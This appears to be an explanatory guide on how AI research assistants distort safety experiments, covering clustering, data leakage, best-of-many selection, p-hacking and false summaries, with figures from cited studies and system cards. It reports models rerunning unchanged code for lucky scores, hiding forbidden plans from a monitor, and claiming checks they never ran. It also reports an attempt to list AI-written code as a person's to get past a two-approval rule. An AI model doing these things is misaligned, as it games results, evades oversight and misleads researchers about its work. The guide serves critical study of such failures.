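The correction assumes that the team wants to say something about prompts of this kind in general. If it cares only about these exact 50 prompts, the standard error of each rate is about 1.1 points, because the only remaining uncertainty is the randomness of the replies. *GYROval* quotes a recommendation by Miller to calculate standard errors from each question's average score, which answers the general question. Where both conditions use the same prompts, *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) advises analysing the difference for each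 one:

```python
ttest_ind(new.refused, old.refused)        # wrong: 1,000 rows per condition

diff = (new.groupby("prompt").refused.mean()
        - old.groupby("prompt").refused.mean())
ttest_1samp(diff, 0)                       # 50 differences, one per prompt
```

How much this helps depends on how strongly the prompts' true refusal rates correlate between the two conditions. At a correlation of 0.8, the 6-point difference has z ≈ 1.7. The first line of code overstates the evidence unless the correlation is above about 0.95.

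*CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* (2026) describes how this error almost affected a study in which three models reviewed the same code changes. On pilot data, pooling all the rows gave p = 0.044 for the main effect, while allowing for repeated reviews of the same change gave p = 0.19 and grouping by software project gave p = 0.25. In *Framing the Narrative* (2026), a study of political framing in language models, the large effects remained significant after the same correction, but several small effects of race and age did not.

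Corrections for clustering can also be unreliable when there are few clusters. *GYROval* warns that the usual formulas need about 50 clusters, and that with 11 to 20, a test designed to have a 5% false positive rate has a rate of 8% to 12%. Safety experiments often have fewer than 50. For the main comparisons, Nadaf drew 50 replies to each of eight standard questions, so those 400 replies form eight clusters. Nadaf treated the prompt as the unit of analysis and used permutation and sign-flip tests, which do not rely on those formulas.

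Published work by human researchers contains the same mistake. In one of Gao and Xiao's ten papers, the agent that checked the methods rated the published grouping of observations invalid because it was too fine. Under the stricter grouping and its alternatives, 95% of the reasonable analyses still found an effect in the published direction, but only 3% were also statistically significant.

### Data leakage

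Data leakage means that information from the test data reaches the training or tuning of the method under test. Suppose the team uses the same 1,000 replies to train a small classifier that predicts, from a model's internal activity, whether it is about to refuse. The assistant writes:

```python
train, test = train_test_split(replies, test_size=0.2)
```

This line splits the replies at random, so nearly every prompt has replies in both the training and test sets. The classifier can then score well by learning which prompts the model tends to refuse. If the prompts' true refusal rates follow a beta distribution, a common model for such data, a classifier that learned nothing else would be right about 80% of the time on this test set but 50% of the time on new prompts. The team should put all replies to a prompt in the same set.

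A classic example of leakage, which Samsonau uses to test a bug detector, is rescaling the data with the mean and standard deviation of the whole dataset before splitting it, so that the training data already reflect the test data. Leakage can also happen without training. Suppose an agent rewrites a scorer's instructions until its labels match a person's on 95 of 100 replies, and the paper reports 95% accuracy. The accuracy on new replies is probably lower, because the agent tuned the instructions on those same 100.

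Leakage was common in research before agents wrote the code. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), whose review Samsonau cites, documented leakage affecting 329 papers in 17 fields. A 2025 review by van de Mortel and van Wingen found procedures consistent with leakage in 45% of the MRI studies in one meta-analysis. Models may have learned this error from people, as they may have learned to write code that hides failures.

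### Conclusions that the test does not support

An assistant can run the correct test and still misreport the result. The corrected analysis of the 50 prompts found no significant difference, but the confidence interval runs from −8 to 20 points, so the data are compatible with a large improvement. An assistant might still write that the new prompt has no effect. This mistake can be serious in safety work, because an experiment that found no sign of deception may have been too small to detect it.

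Agents can also draw conclusions that contradict their own results. Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, ran almost 5,000 analyses with AI agents. In fewer than 1% of them, the agent misread the direction of the effect, for example by declaring a hypothesis supported when the effect went the other way. The AI auditor missed some of these cases, but a simple program that compared the signs could correct them.

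The user's wording can greatly change what an AI assistant concludes from data. Alizadeh and colleagues asked Claude Code to test whether immigration reduces support for social policy. With a neutral prompt, 10% of its runs concluded that the data supported the hypothesis. When the prompt told it to look for supporting findings, 90% did, although the estimates were almost the same. The agent had mostly stopped applying its rule for deciding whether the estimates supported the hypothesis. Few researchers would openly give such an instruction, but "can you show that the new prompt works?" is a milder version of it. Human researchers' conclusions also depend only partly on their results. Among 73 human teams that had analysed the same data, the share of test results that supported the hypothesis explained only about a third of the variation in their conclusions.

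*FIRE-Bench* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on work closer to safety research. The agents received the research questions of 30 published studies of language-model behaviour and had to design the experiments, run them and draw conclusions. They made most of their errors in planning and in drawing conclusions, and fewer in writing or running code. One of the studies had tested whether a patient's race changes a model's medical predictions, by removing every hint of race from the patient notes and then adding a single race label. All the agents skipped the removal, so their comparisons could not isolate the effect of the label. The agents used models from August 2025, and current models probably do better.

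### How often models make each error

*Are LLMs Ready for Scientific Discovery?* (Shi, Ren and colleagues, July 2026) gives the most detailed breakdown of statistical errors. For this benchmark, the researchers asked 15 models questions about scientific datasets and classified the first error in each wrong answer. The models answered directly, not as agents. Each rate below is for the tasks or fields where the researchers reported that error as most common. The examples apply the error categories to the refusal experiment.

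| First error | Meaning | Example | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Misreads the question | Reports refusals for all requests instead of harmful ones | 9.9% (geography) |
| Variable | Uses the wrong data | Analyses the uncorrected grades | 14.5% (physics) |
| Function | Picks or applies the wrong method | Runs an unpaired test on paired data | 37.7% (prediction tasks) |
| Relationship | Misjudges how variables are connected | Credits the prompt with a difference caused by reply length | 32.1% (tasks about mechanisms) |
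| Conclusion | Infers more than the analysis supports | Writes "no effect" when the interval is wide | 10.2% (inference from samples) |

The best model, GPT-5.4, answered 58% of the open-ended questions correctly. It scored 95% on questions that only required describing the data, 67% on statistical inference and 35% on prediction. Small Llama models chose the wrong variable at rates above 30%. Stronger models made fewer scope and variable errors, but method errors persisted and were the most common type for GPT-5.4. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro made fewer method errors and more errors about relationships.

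This pattern means that a strong model's analysis can look right because it addresses the correct question and uses the correct columns, yet still apply the wrong statistical test. The exact scores deserve less weight than the pattern. Shi and colleagues recorded only the first error in each answer, so their results probably leave out many later errors by the weaker models. A small Llama model also rose from 5% to 53%, almost matching the best models, after training on the benchmark's own questions. This suggests that the scores partly measure familiarity with this type of question.

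Rechtorík, Dušek and Kasner (2026), in *Can LLM Coding Agents Reason About Time Series?*, did test agents that write and run code. In this June 2026 study, two open models, gpt-oss-120b and qwen3-next-80b, answered multiple-choice questions about series of measurements over time. Agents that could only query the data through code got 63% right, and agents that could also read the raw numbers got 69% right. A judge model then looked for several kinds of problem in each answer, so one answer can count in more than one row:

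| Problem | Code only | Code and raw numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupported assumption | 35% | 29% |
| Wrong interpretation of results | 33% | 32% |
| Misunderstood concept | 32% | 31% |
| Insufficient evidence | 30% | 25% |
| Right strategy, wrong method | 24% | 19% |
| Wrong overall strategy | 10% | 9% |
| Coding mistake that affects the result | 4% | 3% |
| Invented values | 0% | 0% |

Coding mistakes were rare compared with mistakes of method and interpretation. In one case, an agent measured the period of a wave by counting how often the values changed sign. Halfway through, the values stopped changing sign, and the agent concluded that the wave had ended. In another, the agent's code kept failing, so it decided to "assume that the correlation is positive" and answered on that basis.

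These rates are approximate. The judge was gpt-oss-120b, one of the two models under test. It agreed with human labels 90% of the time, but on only 36 examples, and the two human annotators agreed with each other only moderately. Both models are also much weaker than the agents safety researchers now use.

### How far AI analysts disagree

Benchmarks need a known right answer, which real research questions lack. Several 2026 studies therefore gave many agents the same dataset and question and measured how much their answers varied.

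Bertran and colleagues used three datasets, four models and five versions of the prompt, which ranged from sceptical to openly encouraging a search for favourable results. They told every agent exactly which quantity to estimate, but on a question about television news and political views, some analyses that passed an AI audit found a positive effect and others a negative one. About a third of all runs failed the audit, some because the agent had invented its results. With a neutral prompt, 23% of runs failed, but only 5% of those by Claude Sonnet 4.5, the best model in the study on this measure.

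Gao and Xiao gave 150 Claude Code agents ten years of trading data for one fund and asked how six features of the market had changed. For four of the six questions, the middle half of the agents' estimates spanned more than three times a typical agent's standard error. Most of the spread came from a few choices. Agents that measured trading volume in dollars found growth of 6.1% a year, while those that counted shares found a fall of 4.6%, and this choice explained 95% of the variation in their estimates. Neither answer is a mistake, but a reader who saw only one, with its narrow error bar, would be misled.

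Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, collected 4,392 analyses of immigration and support for the welfare state that had passed an AI review of their methods. They found that 71% of the estimates were negative and the rest mostly positive. The central 95% of estimates spanned a range about 2.8 times as wide as the average confidence interval of a single analysis. Some of this spread was deliberate, because the researchers had given many of the AI agents running the analyses a belief for or against immigration.

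Alizadeh and colleagues studied almost the same question and found less cause for concern. They ran Claude Code with Opus 4.7 and Codex with GPT-5.5 twenty times each, and most of the confidence intervals included zero, as they had for human teams. Telling the agents that they held anti-immigration views changed their methods but not their overall estimates. The studies used different models and set-ups, so they do not directly contradict each other. In Miao and colleagues' study, agents with opposite beliefs started with nearly identical results, but these diverged over ten rounds in which the agents saw their results and chose what to try next. This suggests that the agents selected analyses after seeing the results.

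Several runs of the same agent can agree simply because the agent tends to make the same choice each time, so agreement is an unreliable check for a small team. In Gao and Xiao's study, every Opus agent measured market efficiency in one way and 87% of the Sonnet agents measured it in another. When they repeated the experiment with 35 Codex agents, 34 measured trading volume in shares, and the range of estimates for it shrank from 10.7 to 1.7 percentage points a year. None of the 150 Claude agents tried an approach that 58% of human teams had used, though the wording of the instructions may have discouraged it.

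Safety experiments probably leave less room for disagreement than market or survey data, because researchers design them and control what varies. The Claude and Codex agents agreed almost exactly when the measure was unambiguous, as with the gap between buying and selling prices, for which both groups had a median estimate of −6.2% a year. But a refusal rate is more ambiguous than that price gap until someone decides how to count partial refusals and repeated samples.

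## Reporting the best of many runs

When someone tries many methods and reports the one with the highest score, that score usually overstates the method's true performance, even if every run and analysis was sound. This is a selection effect, which arises because the highest score tends to reflect good luck as well as a good method.

### How large the effect is

Suppose an agent tries 150 ways of training a model to refuse harmful requests and scores each on 200 yes/no items. Suppose also that every method has a true score of 50%. The standard error of each score is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 200), or 3.5 percentage points. The highest of 150 draws from a bell curve is on average about 2.65 standard deviations above the mean, so the best method should score about 50 + 2.65 × 3.5 ≈ 59%. The agent then reports a nine-point improvement that does not exist. The same method's expected score on 200 new items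 is 50%.

Significance tests have the same problem. If a team tests k useless methods at the usual 5% level, and the tests are independent, the chance that at least one looks effective is 1 − 0.95^k.

| Equally good methods tried | Expected overstatement of the best score | Chance of at least one false positive |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points | 5% |
| 5 | 4.1 points | 23% |
| 10 | 5.4 points | 40% |
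| 20 | 6.6 points | 64% |
| 50 | 8.0 points | 92% |
| 150 | 9.4 points | 99.95% |

Testing ten methods produces more than half the overstatement of testing 150, so the problem also affects someone who tries only ten versions of a prompt. Adding test items reduces the overstatement slowly. With 800 items per method instead of 200, the best of 150 methods would still look almost five points better than it is.

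The example is pessimistic in two ways. First, methods tested on the same 200 items have correlated errors, because an easy set of items raises every score. If the correlation between any two methods' errors is 0.5, the overstatement falls from 9.4 to 6.6 points. Second, real methods differ in quality. If their true scores have a standard deviation of seven points, twice that of the noise, the winner should score about 21 points above the average method, and about 17 of those points will reflect a real difference in quality. A wide search is therefore often worth doing, but it is a mistake to report the score used to choose the winner as if it were a fresh measurement.

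### Why agents make it worse

People have always reported their best runs, but repeating an experiment used to take up their time. An agent can repeat one overnight for a few dollars. It is often told to improve a particular number, and rerunning the experiment is sometimes the easiest way to do that. The person who reads the agent's summary may never learn how many runs there were.

Anthropic describes such a case in its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview. A user had asked the model to speed up a piece of code. After finishing the optimisation, the model ran about 160 more experiments, many with names such as "grind" and "finalgrind", and most of them measured identical code again. The model noted a stable median of about 7.58 microseconds but recorded one measurement of 7.473 microseconds as "NEW BEST".

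That measurement was 1.4% below the median, or about two standard deviations. If timings follow a bell curve, there is about a 90% chance that at least one of 100 reruns of unchanged code will be this fast. In its notes, the model described the runs as "same code, lucky measurement", and in its reasoning it planned eight more "to get a lucky low".

This was a performance task, not a safety experiment, and Anthropic chose the example to show where the model fell short of the company's research staff. The harm is small in a speed test because anyone can time the code again, but a model that did the same thing in the refusal experiment would keep resampling the replies until the new prompt came out ahead.

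### Automated alignment researchers

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) gives figures on this behaviour in safety research itself. In the study, done in Anthropic's fellowship programme, agents searched for training methods to fix ten known faults in small open AI models with two to seven billion parameters. The faults include deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user against the truth) and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training).

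For each fault, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. In each round, an agent read a shared survey of the literature and a leaderboard of earlier results, proposed a method, trained the target model for about 30 minutes on one GPU and submitted it for scoring. It then posted the result for the other agents and started again. The score measured what share of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result the method closed, combined over three to five benchmarks. A method had to improve every benchmark to score above zero. An agent cost about $4 an hour, while the study paid its human researchers $150 an hour.

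For all ten faults, the agents' top method on the leaderboard also beat the untrained model on a held-out benchmark that the agents never saw and did not know by name. In its summary of the study, Anthropic highlights deception, where the agents' best method closed an average of 85% of the gap across several runs, compared with an average of 20% for methods proposed by six experienced safety researchers.

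That figure compares the best of more than 150 attempts with an average. The agents' best method did only 20% better than the best human proposal. Chen and colleagues warn that the agents' result is biased upwards because it is the best of roughly 150 scored methods. They also decline to treat the contest as a direct comparison, because the human researchers had up to eight hours to write a proposal and could not revise it after seeing a score.

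A rough calculation shows the likely size of the bias. The safety benchmarks had about 200 test items on average. Suppose a fault has three benchmarks, the untrained model scores 50% on each, and 150 equally good methods truly close half of the gap. The best of them would appear to close about 59%, a bias of nine points. That is far too small to explain the difference between 85% and 20%, but it might account for a fair part of the lead over the best human proposal.

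Selection may also have hidden damage to the model's general abilities. The study rejected any method that clearly damaged these abilities, which it measured with 200 or 300 questions on each of three tests. With so few questions, the check could miss a loss of up to 11 to 13 points. Scores for following instructions fell for all ten reported methods, though each drop was within its margin of error. If the methods had no effect on this ability, all ten scores would fall only about once in a thousand times, so the loss is probably real. A search that selects only for high safety scores does not filter out damage that the check can't detect.

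### What the monitor flagged

After the runs, Chen and colleagues had AI models read the full record of each attempt, including the agent's reasoning, and look for cheating. The models flagged 39 of 1,601 methods (2.4%). In 26 of the 39, the agent had resubmitted the same model to try to get a higher score from noise. One agent reasoned that scoring was "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model", so replication was rational. In the others, the agent had imitated the benchmarks' format in the training data or disguised a forbidden plan from the reviewing model.

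Only one flagged attempt reached the top three on its leaderboard, and it was a lucky rerun of a method that already worked well. No flagged attempt became the method that the study reported for a fault. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most of the cheating, because Opus 4.8 still tends to state plans to cheat in its reasoning, but it says this may not hold for future models.

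It is reassuring that the agents rarely cheated, but the selection effect depends little on cheating. An agent that honestly tries 150 different methods and reports the best one produces the same upward bias as in the calculation above. Deleting the 26 reruns would leave more than 1,500 honest attempts and nearly all of the bias.

### Safeguards in the study

Before training a model, each agent had to write a short paper describing the method, without results. The system froze this text and published it with the score, so the agent could not substitute a new rationale after the score came out. A monitoring model compared the description with the code and rejected the method if the two differed in any important way. Any later edit to the code required a new approval. Small teams can also freeze a description before training with little effort.

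A separate evaluator scored the agents' trained models and returned only summary numbers. The test data belonged to a different user account, and the operating system denied the agents access to it. An agent therefore couldn't change the scorer or leave out a bad result. The leaderboard also kept a count of all attempts, which readers need to judge how impressive the best one is.

A frozen description and an honest scorer still allow 150 tries, so neither measure removes the selection effect. Only the held-out benchmark does, and only while nobody uses it to choose a method. Chen and colleagues did use it to choose. From the leaders on the leaderboard, they picked the method with the best held-out score for further testing. Because that score was now itself selected, they took their final measurement with Petri, which had played no part in the choice. Petri is an open-source tool in which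 one AI model holds long conversations with another and tries to provoke bad behaviour.

In a second experiment, they dropped this separation and used Petri both to select the best attempt and to measure its result. Claude Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 sets of training data on an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8, aiming to raise that model's Petri score. The best attempt reached 65%, compared with 72% for the released model. Since 65% is the highest of more than 50 noisy scores, the true gap is probably somewhat larger than seven points.

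### Selection built into the system

The agents in that study broke the rules by rerunning models, but other systems select results by design. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) examined Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two open-source programs that carry out machine-learning research from the idea to the finished paper. It looked for four pitfalls: choosing convenient benchmarks, data leakage, misuse of metrics and selecting results after the fact.

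To keep the systems from relying on remembered answers, the researchers invented a task in which a program has to learn a hidden rule about sequences of coloured shapes. They then built a separate test for each pitfall.

| Pitfall | Test | Agent Laboratory | The AI Scientist v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convenient benchmarks | Choose 4 of 20 datasets of hidden difficulty, with the best known score shown for each | Took the first four on the list in 82% of selections | 47% of choices came from the easiest fifth, against 18% when no scores were shown |
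| Data leakage | Flip 20% or 30% of the labels, so that an honest method can't score above 80% or 70% | No use of test data for training | No use of test data for training |
| Misuse of metrics | Offer two equally valid metrics, one of which the test data make look worse | Choice followed the order in the prompt | Often replaced both with metrics of its own |
| Selection after the fact | Reverse the test scores of five candidate experiments and see whether the choice changes | Choice changed | Choice changed a great deal |

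In the leakage test, Luo and colleagues unexpectedly found that The AI Scientist v2 sometimes reported accuracies far above the possible maximum, including three scores of 100%. It had used only part of the dataset it was given or made up an easier one, but had not trained on the test data. The finished paper sometimes did not mention the change of dataset. Agent Laboratory did the same in two of its 20 runs. Neither system seemed to pick the more flattering metric on purpose. When the prompt listed one metric first, Agent Laboratory reported only that metric in all 20 runs, whether or not it made the results look better.

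The fourth test is the most relevant to the selection effect. Both systems run several candidate experiments, and a component called the reward function selects which to build on or report. Good machine-learning practice is to base that choice on training and validation data and leave the test data untouched until the end. Luo and colleagues took sets of five candidates with a clear order from best to worst and then reversed only their test scores. A reward function that ignored the test data would have kept choosing the same candidate.

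After the reversal, Agent Laboratory chose the candidate with the best training and validation results in 43.5% of trials, down from 78.5%. The AI Scientist v2 did so in 31.5% of trials, down from 82%, and in 49% it chose the candidate that was worst on everything except the test data, which it had never done before the reversal. A paper that reports the winner's test score is then reporting the best of several, and readers can't tell this from the text.

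Both systems ran on models from 2025 or earlier, and newer models would probably choose benchmarks and metrics more sensibly. The last result depends less on the model, because the developers had given the reward function access to the test scores, and a stronger model in the same position would still have that access.

### What a reader can see

Luo and colleagues then tested whether a reviewer could find these pitfalls. For each pitfall, they assembled 200 research projects, half of which contained it, so guessing would be right half of the time. An AI model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, judged every project twice, first from the paper alone and then from the paper, the code and the logs of the whole process.

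| Pitfall | Accuracy with the paper alone | Accuracy with paper, logs and code |
|---|---|---|
| Convenient benchmarks | 57.5% | 72.5% |
| Data leakage | 45.5% | 80.0% |
| Misuse of metrics | 49.0% | 73.5% |
| Selection after the fact | 53.5% | 70.0% |
| All four | 51.4% | 74.0% |

The reviewing model did no better than chance when it saw only the paper. A paper that reports one good result looks the same whether there was one experiment or fifty. Luo and colleagues recommend that journals and conferences require logs and code with any AI-generated paper.

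The improvement on leakage may be somewhat overstated. Neither system had leaked test data, so the researchers planted the examples by hand, editing both the code and the logs, and planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones. Even when it could see everything, the reviewer wrongly flagged 30% of the sound projects. If one project in ten had a pitfall, about three-quarters of the reviewer's warnings would be wrong. Such a reviewer can help a person decide where to look, but its verdict should not be final.

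### Agents asked for a significant result

In these examples the agent was trying to improve a benchmark score. When researchers instead ask an agent to find something interesting in a dataset, the number to improve is the p-value, the probability of a result at least this strong if there were no real effect. *Inference After Coding Agents* (Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich, 2026) tested this in November 2026 on data with no real effect.

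Researchers simulated 100 trials of an employment programme, each with 2,000 participants. Each trial measured nine outcomes after six and twelve months, and the programme had no effect on any of them. The researchers asked an AI agent for one "compelling, defensible finding" and let it choose the outcome, participants and control variables. An analysis fixed in advance would produce a significant result in about 5% of such trials. GPT-6-Luna reported a significant result in 98% of them, GPT-6.1-Sol in 88%, Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 74% and Claude Opus 5.5 in 54%.

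The error lay entirely in which analysis the agent chose to report. When Gunsilius and colleagues ran Luna's programs on new data without an effect, the programs gave significant results 4% to 6% of the time, as they should. By the formula above, testing each of the 18 outcome measures once would give a false positive in about 60% of trials if the measures were independent. Luna's rate was 98%, which suggests that it also searched through subgroups and different sets of controls.

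The prompt gently pressed the agents to find something. It also encouraged them to explain their choice and discuss how exploratory the finding was. A safety researcher makes much the same request when asking an assistant for the most interesting result in a folder of transcripts.

Agents respond less predictably when the request is more explicit. Gunsilius and colleagues gave several models the data from a famous study of minimum wages and fast-food jobs, and asked for the most statistically compelling finding. The GPT models were nearly twice as likely to report a given analysis when it was significant. Claude Sonnet 5.5 showed no such tendency, and declined to lead with the strongest result because "picking the smallest p-value from about 30 looks would overstate the evidence". Yet the same model had reported false findings in 74% of the simulated trials. Alizadeh and colleagues also found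 a large difference between agents. The instruction to select supportive results turned nearly all of Claude Code's verdicts into support, but raised the number of Codex runs that reported support only from 3 to 5 out of 20.

When Gunsilius and colleagues repeated Miao and colleagues' experiment, agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 again tended to report results that suited the belief about immigration in their prompt. The effect disappeared with Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6-Luna, and none of these newer agents reported a significant result in line with its assigned belief. Newer models may therefore resist being told what to think about a subject but still search hard when asked for a compelling result.

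### Corrections by the agent and by replay

Many of these agents try to correct for the problem. In the simulated trials, Sol, Sonnet and Opus adjusted nearly all of their significant findings for the number of tests they had run, which by their own count was a median of more than 300. But they never returned the adjusted p-value as the finding, and only 7% to 25% of the reports on significant findings gave it in the opening.

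The adjustments are also unreliable. A standard correction requires the analyst to fix the list of tests before seeing the data. The agents counted the tests they ran, and that number depended on what they found along the way. In the minimum-wage study, Sol counted 26 tests, and its correction raised the p-value from 0.027 to 0.70. On random subsets of the same data, its count ranged from 6 to 194.

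Gunsilius and colleagues propose a different correction, which uses the fact that an agent, unlike a person, can start again with no memory of the first attempt. They draw many random subsets of the data and run the original analysis on each. Then they sort the subsets into those where the result looks at least as strong as the original and those where it looks weaker, and give each one to a fresh copy of the agent with the same prompt. If the agent picks the original analysis equally often in both groups, its choice did not depend on the result. If it picks the analysis more often where the result is strong, the p-value rises:

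corrected p = p × a / (p × a + (1 − p) × b)

Here, a is how often the agent picks the analysis again where it looks strong, and b is how often it does so where it looks weak. In the minimum-wage study, Luna's original p-value was 0.025. With a = 12.6% and b = 7.2%, the corrected value is 0.043.

In the simulated trials without an effect, the method cut Luna's false positives from 98% to 5%. It needed 640 further agent runs for each analysis, which few small teams would pay for. When the researchers added a moderate effect on employment, the corrected test detected it in only about 50% of trials. A plain test of employment, chosen before anyone looked at the data, would have detected it in 79% with no reruns.

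## Written accounts that do not match the work done

The inflated scores in the previous section came from runs that took place. An assistant can also describe the work incorrectly in a summary, log or draft, even when the code and results file are correct.

Many of these mistakes are confabulations, which are confident claims or explanations that the model wrote without checking them. They can concern details that research summaries usually include, such as how many runs finished, which checks the team made and why the result came out as it did.

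### Correct code, wrong summary

Suppose the code in the refusal experiment works perfectly. The assistant's summary can still go wrong in at least five ways:

| What happened | Sentence in the summary | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 214 of the 300 requests have finished, and the settings file lists 300 | "All 300 requests are complete." | A target read as progress |
| The assistant read the scorer's code but never ran it on a labelled reply | "I tested the scorer." | A check reported but not made |
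| The assistant did not open the error log | "No calls failed." | A guess stated as a finding |
| Refusals rose, and nobody looked into why | "The new wording on medical advice caused the increase." | An invented cause |
| The scorer could not classify 36 of the 300 replies, so the program left them out | "The model refuses 78% of harmful requests." | A dropped caveat |

In the last row, 206 (78%) of the 264 replies that the scorer could classify were refusals. The true rate could be from 69% to 81%, depending on what the other 36 replies contain. A reader could work this out from the results file but not from the summary.

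The usual precautions for code don't catch a written account that misdescribes the work. Rerunning the program gives the same correct numbers, and automated tests don't check prose. Someone has to compare the account with the files, and fewer people now do. A researcher who wrote and ran a script would usually know whether it had finished. An agent that works overnight may leave hundreds of changed lines, thousands of transcripts and a one-paragraph summary, and the researcher will often decide what to do next based on the summary.

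Wrong accounts also spread, because agents use text as input for later work. Claude can keep memory files, which are notes it writes in one session and reads at the start of another. It can also hand parts of a task to subagents, which are separate copies of the model that report back in writing. The main agent can therefore mistake a subagent's guess for a fact and repeat it to the researcher, and the guess can end up in the paper. In one of the two independent experiments described later, the research log did not match the scripts.

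### A tutorial that kept failing its fact-checks

Anthropic documented two examples in its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview. It chose them, like the reruns of identical code, to illustrate shortcomings, so they don't indicate how often such errors happen.

In the first, a user asked the model for a tutorial on adapting speed-up techniques for graphics processors to a different type of AI chip. The model produced a long web page with interactive figures. Over 38 turns, the user caught errors four times.

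The first error was the most basic. The model had built the tutorial around a technique that the production models did not use. It had read the technique's source code but had not checked what production used. Some turns later, when the user asked why a particular statement was true, the model worked through it again from first principles and conceded that it was false.

The user then asked for a "triple-check", which turned up four more mistakes, including the invented function mentioned earlier and a diagram with the stages of a process in the wrong order. According to Anthropic, the user asked for fact-checking twice and still found errors afterwards.

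In the last error, the AI assistant reported that a training run was complete and had processed 100% of its target tokens. When the user doubted this, the assistant checked again and found that the number it had taken for tokens processed was the target itself, which stays the same throughout training. The loss, a measure of prediction error that falls as training proceeds, was also too high for a finished run.

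Reporting that training is complete when it isn't could easily spoil a safety experiment. Suppose a team trains a model on bad advice to see whether it starts to behave badly elsewhere. If the assistant declares the training complete when it is 40% done, the team tests a partly trained model, finds little bad behaviour and may conclude that such training is fairly harmless.

Anthropic observed that the model did not verify its claims before writing them down, although it could reach the right answer when asked. Lack of ability was therefore not the main problem.

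### Two explanations and one test

In the second example, a user and the model were simplifying an agent harness, the program that passes messages and tools to a model. Whenever a background task finished, the program added the result to the conversation as a user message, followed by a made-up assistant reply, "Acknowledged." The user wanted to know whether the made-up reply was necessary, which depended on whether Anthropic's API rejects two user messages in a row.

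The model searched the code and answered that the padding wasn't necessary, because the API accepts consecutive user messages. It said the padding was probably there to help with caching, in which the provider stores the part of a conversation it has already processed. The model cited specific settings in the code, and its explanation sounded well informed.

In its next answer, the model withdrew the explanation about caching and wrote the opposite, that Anthropic's API requires user and assistant messages to alternate and returns an error if they do not. In its reasoning, it had supported this with an outdated sentence from the documentation, which it recalled from memory.

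The user asked the model to test this. It sent two consecutive user messages, first through a software library and then directly to the API, and both calls succeeded. It then wrote that it had been "wrong on all counts", which was also inaccurate. Its first answer about the API had been right, and only its explanation about caching was unfounded.

So the model had replaced a correct answer with a wrong one. Repeatedly asking a model "are you sure?" may change its answer without improving it, and an apology from the model is weak evidence that it was wrong. The test worked because its result did not depend on the model's judgment. It did not show why someone had added the padding, and the model now listed a few possible reasons without choosing one.

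If refusals fall for one category of request, an assistant asked why will usually give an explanation, even if it has not tested it. If the explanation blames a sentence in the prompt, the team can test it by removing that sentence and running the category again, which may take only a few minutes.

Anthropic said that problems like these recurred in its models. Several full-time employees had been working on them for months, and the company did not expect more feedback or better prompting to resolve them in general.

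### Failures in 886 internal uses

In June 2026 Anthropic published something closer to a measurement. The system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of one model with different safeguards, includes a review of 886 day-to-day uses of a nearly final version inside the company. Claude read the transcripts and looked for clear, fixable problems and for mistakes that a competent employee would not make. Anthropic then grouped the problems into clusters and chose five examples:

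| Cluster | Uses, out of 886 | Anthropic's example |
|---|---|---|
| Stated an unverified guess as fact | 41 (4.6%) | Reported a faulty software release as healthy |
| Reported work as done or verified when it wasn't | 16 (1.8%) | Claimed an end-to-end test that it had not run |
| Worked around a block instead of stopping | 9 (1.0%) | Tried to record its own code as a person's |
| Ignored an instruction or required step | 4 (0.5%) | Risked interrupting the user's video meeting |
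| Invented details that it had never observed | 3 (0.3%) | Reported a security flaw from an empty test |

*Mythos 5 Failure Log* (2026), a blog post about the card, reports 886 sessions, six recurring failure patterns and five case studies. The figures match the card, but the list of patterns does not. Anthropic's six patterns are tags it attached to the examples: safeguard circumvention, fabrication, skipped cheap verification, reckless action, failed correction and instruction following. The blog post instead lists the five clusters from the table and adds one of the tags, failed correction, for which Anthropic gave no count.

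Three of the clusters concern false accounts of the work, and together they cover 60 uses, or 6.8%, if no use appears in more than one. At that rate, a researcher who relies on ten such sessions has about an even chance of receiving at least one false account. The figure is rough because Claude did the searching and may have missed errors that were hard to see from the transcript, or flagged some that were harmless.

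In the software release example, a user switched on a change and asked Claude to watch for errors. After about six minutes Claude reported no errors, and an hour later it still saw no reason to reverse the change. It had been searching for one type of error while 77,000 errors accumulated under different names. An assistant could make the same mistake in the refusal experiment by searching the log for "timeout" and reporting that no calls failed, when many had failed because the server was overloaded.

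Claude's later account of the incident was also wrong. It first estimated that 37,000 to 54,000 requests had been affected, but the true number was about a million, because the worst-affected requests never produced the log entry it was counting. It also linked the incident to an alert that had fired about three and a half minutes before the change went live. A subagent had reported the time of the alert, and Claude passed the claim along without noticing that the alert came before the change that had supposedly caused it. The user's doubts exposed an error three times during the review.

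Claude edited a program that produces revenue reports, ran four real checks that did not involve executing the program, and then wrote that it had verified the work "end-to-end". The program failed immediately when the user ran it. This type of claim is hard to spot because most of it is true. If the summary had listed the four checks by name, the user would have known that nobody had run the program yet.

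For the security flaw, Claude opened a test session to find out whether two stored passwords with the same name could be confused, but did nothing in it. Its report still called the result "indeterminate" and warned that one customer's requests could use another customer's credentials. When the user asked for proof, Claude found that the session contained no activity. It explained that "indeterminate" implied it had seen varying results, "when the truth is we never looked".

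The attempt to record code under a person's name belongs to a different cluster, but it too would have falsified a record. Changes written by an agent needed two approvals, and Claude had saved an instruction in its memory files to always name the user as the author, so that one approval would be enough. A permission check stopped the attempt. If it had succeeded, the project's history would have misled anyone who later used it to find the AI-written lines.

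These were among the worst cases, but a session that Anthropic presented as typical also contains a smaller false claim. An engineer had asked Claude to translate safety evaluation prompts into six languages. The translation succeeded, but Claude submitted the code as "verified by tonight's run" when it had changed the code after that run. The engineer had to press Claude to run the final version. Assistants can also find errors in written accounts. In another typical session, an interpretability researcher's assistant checked a description in the existing code and found it inaccurate.

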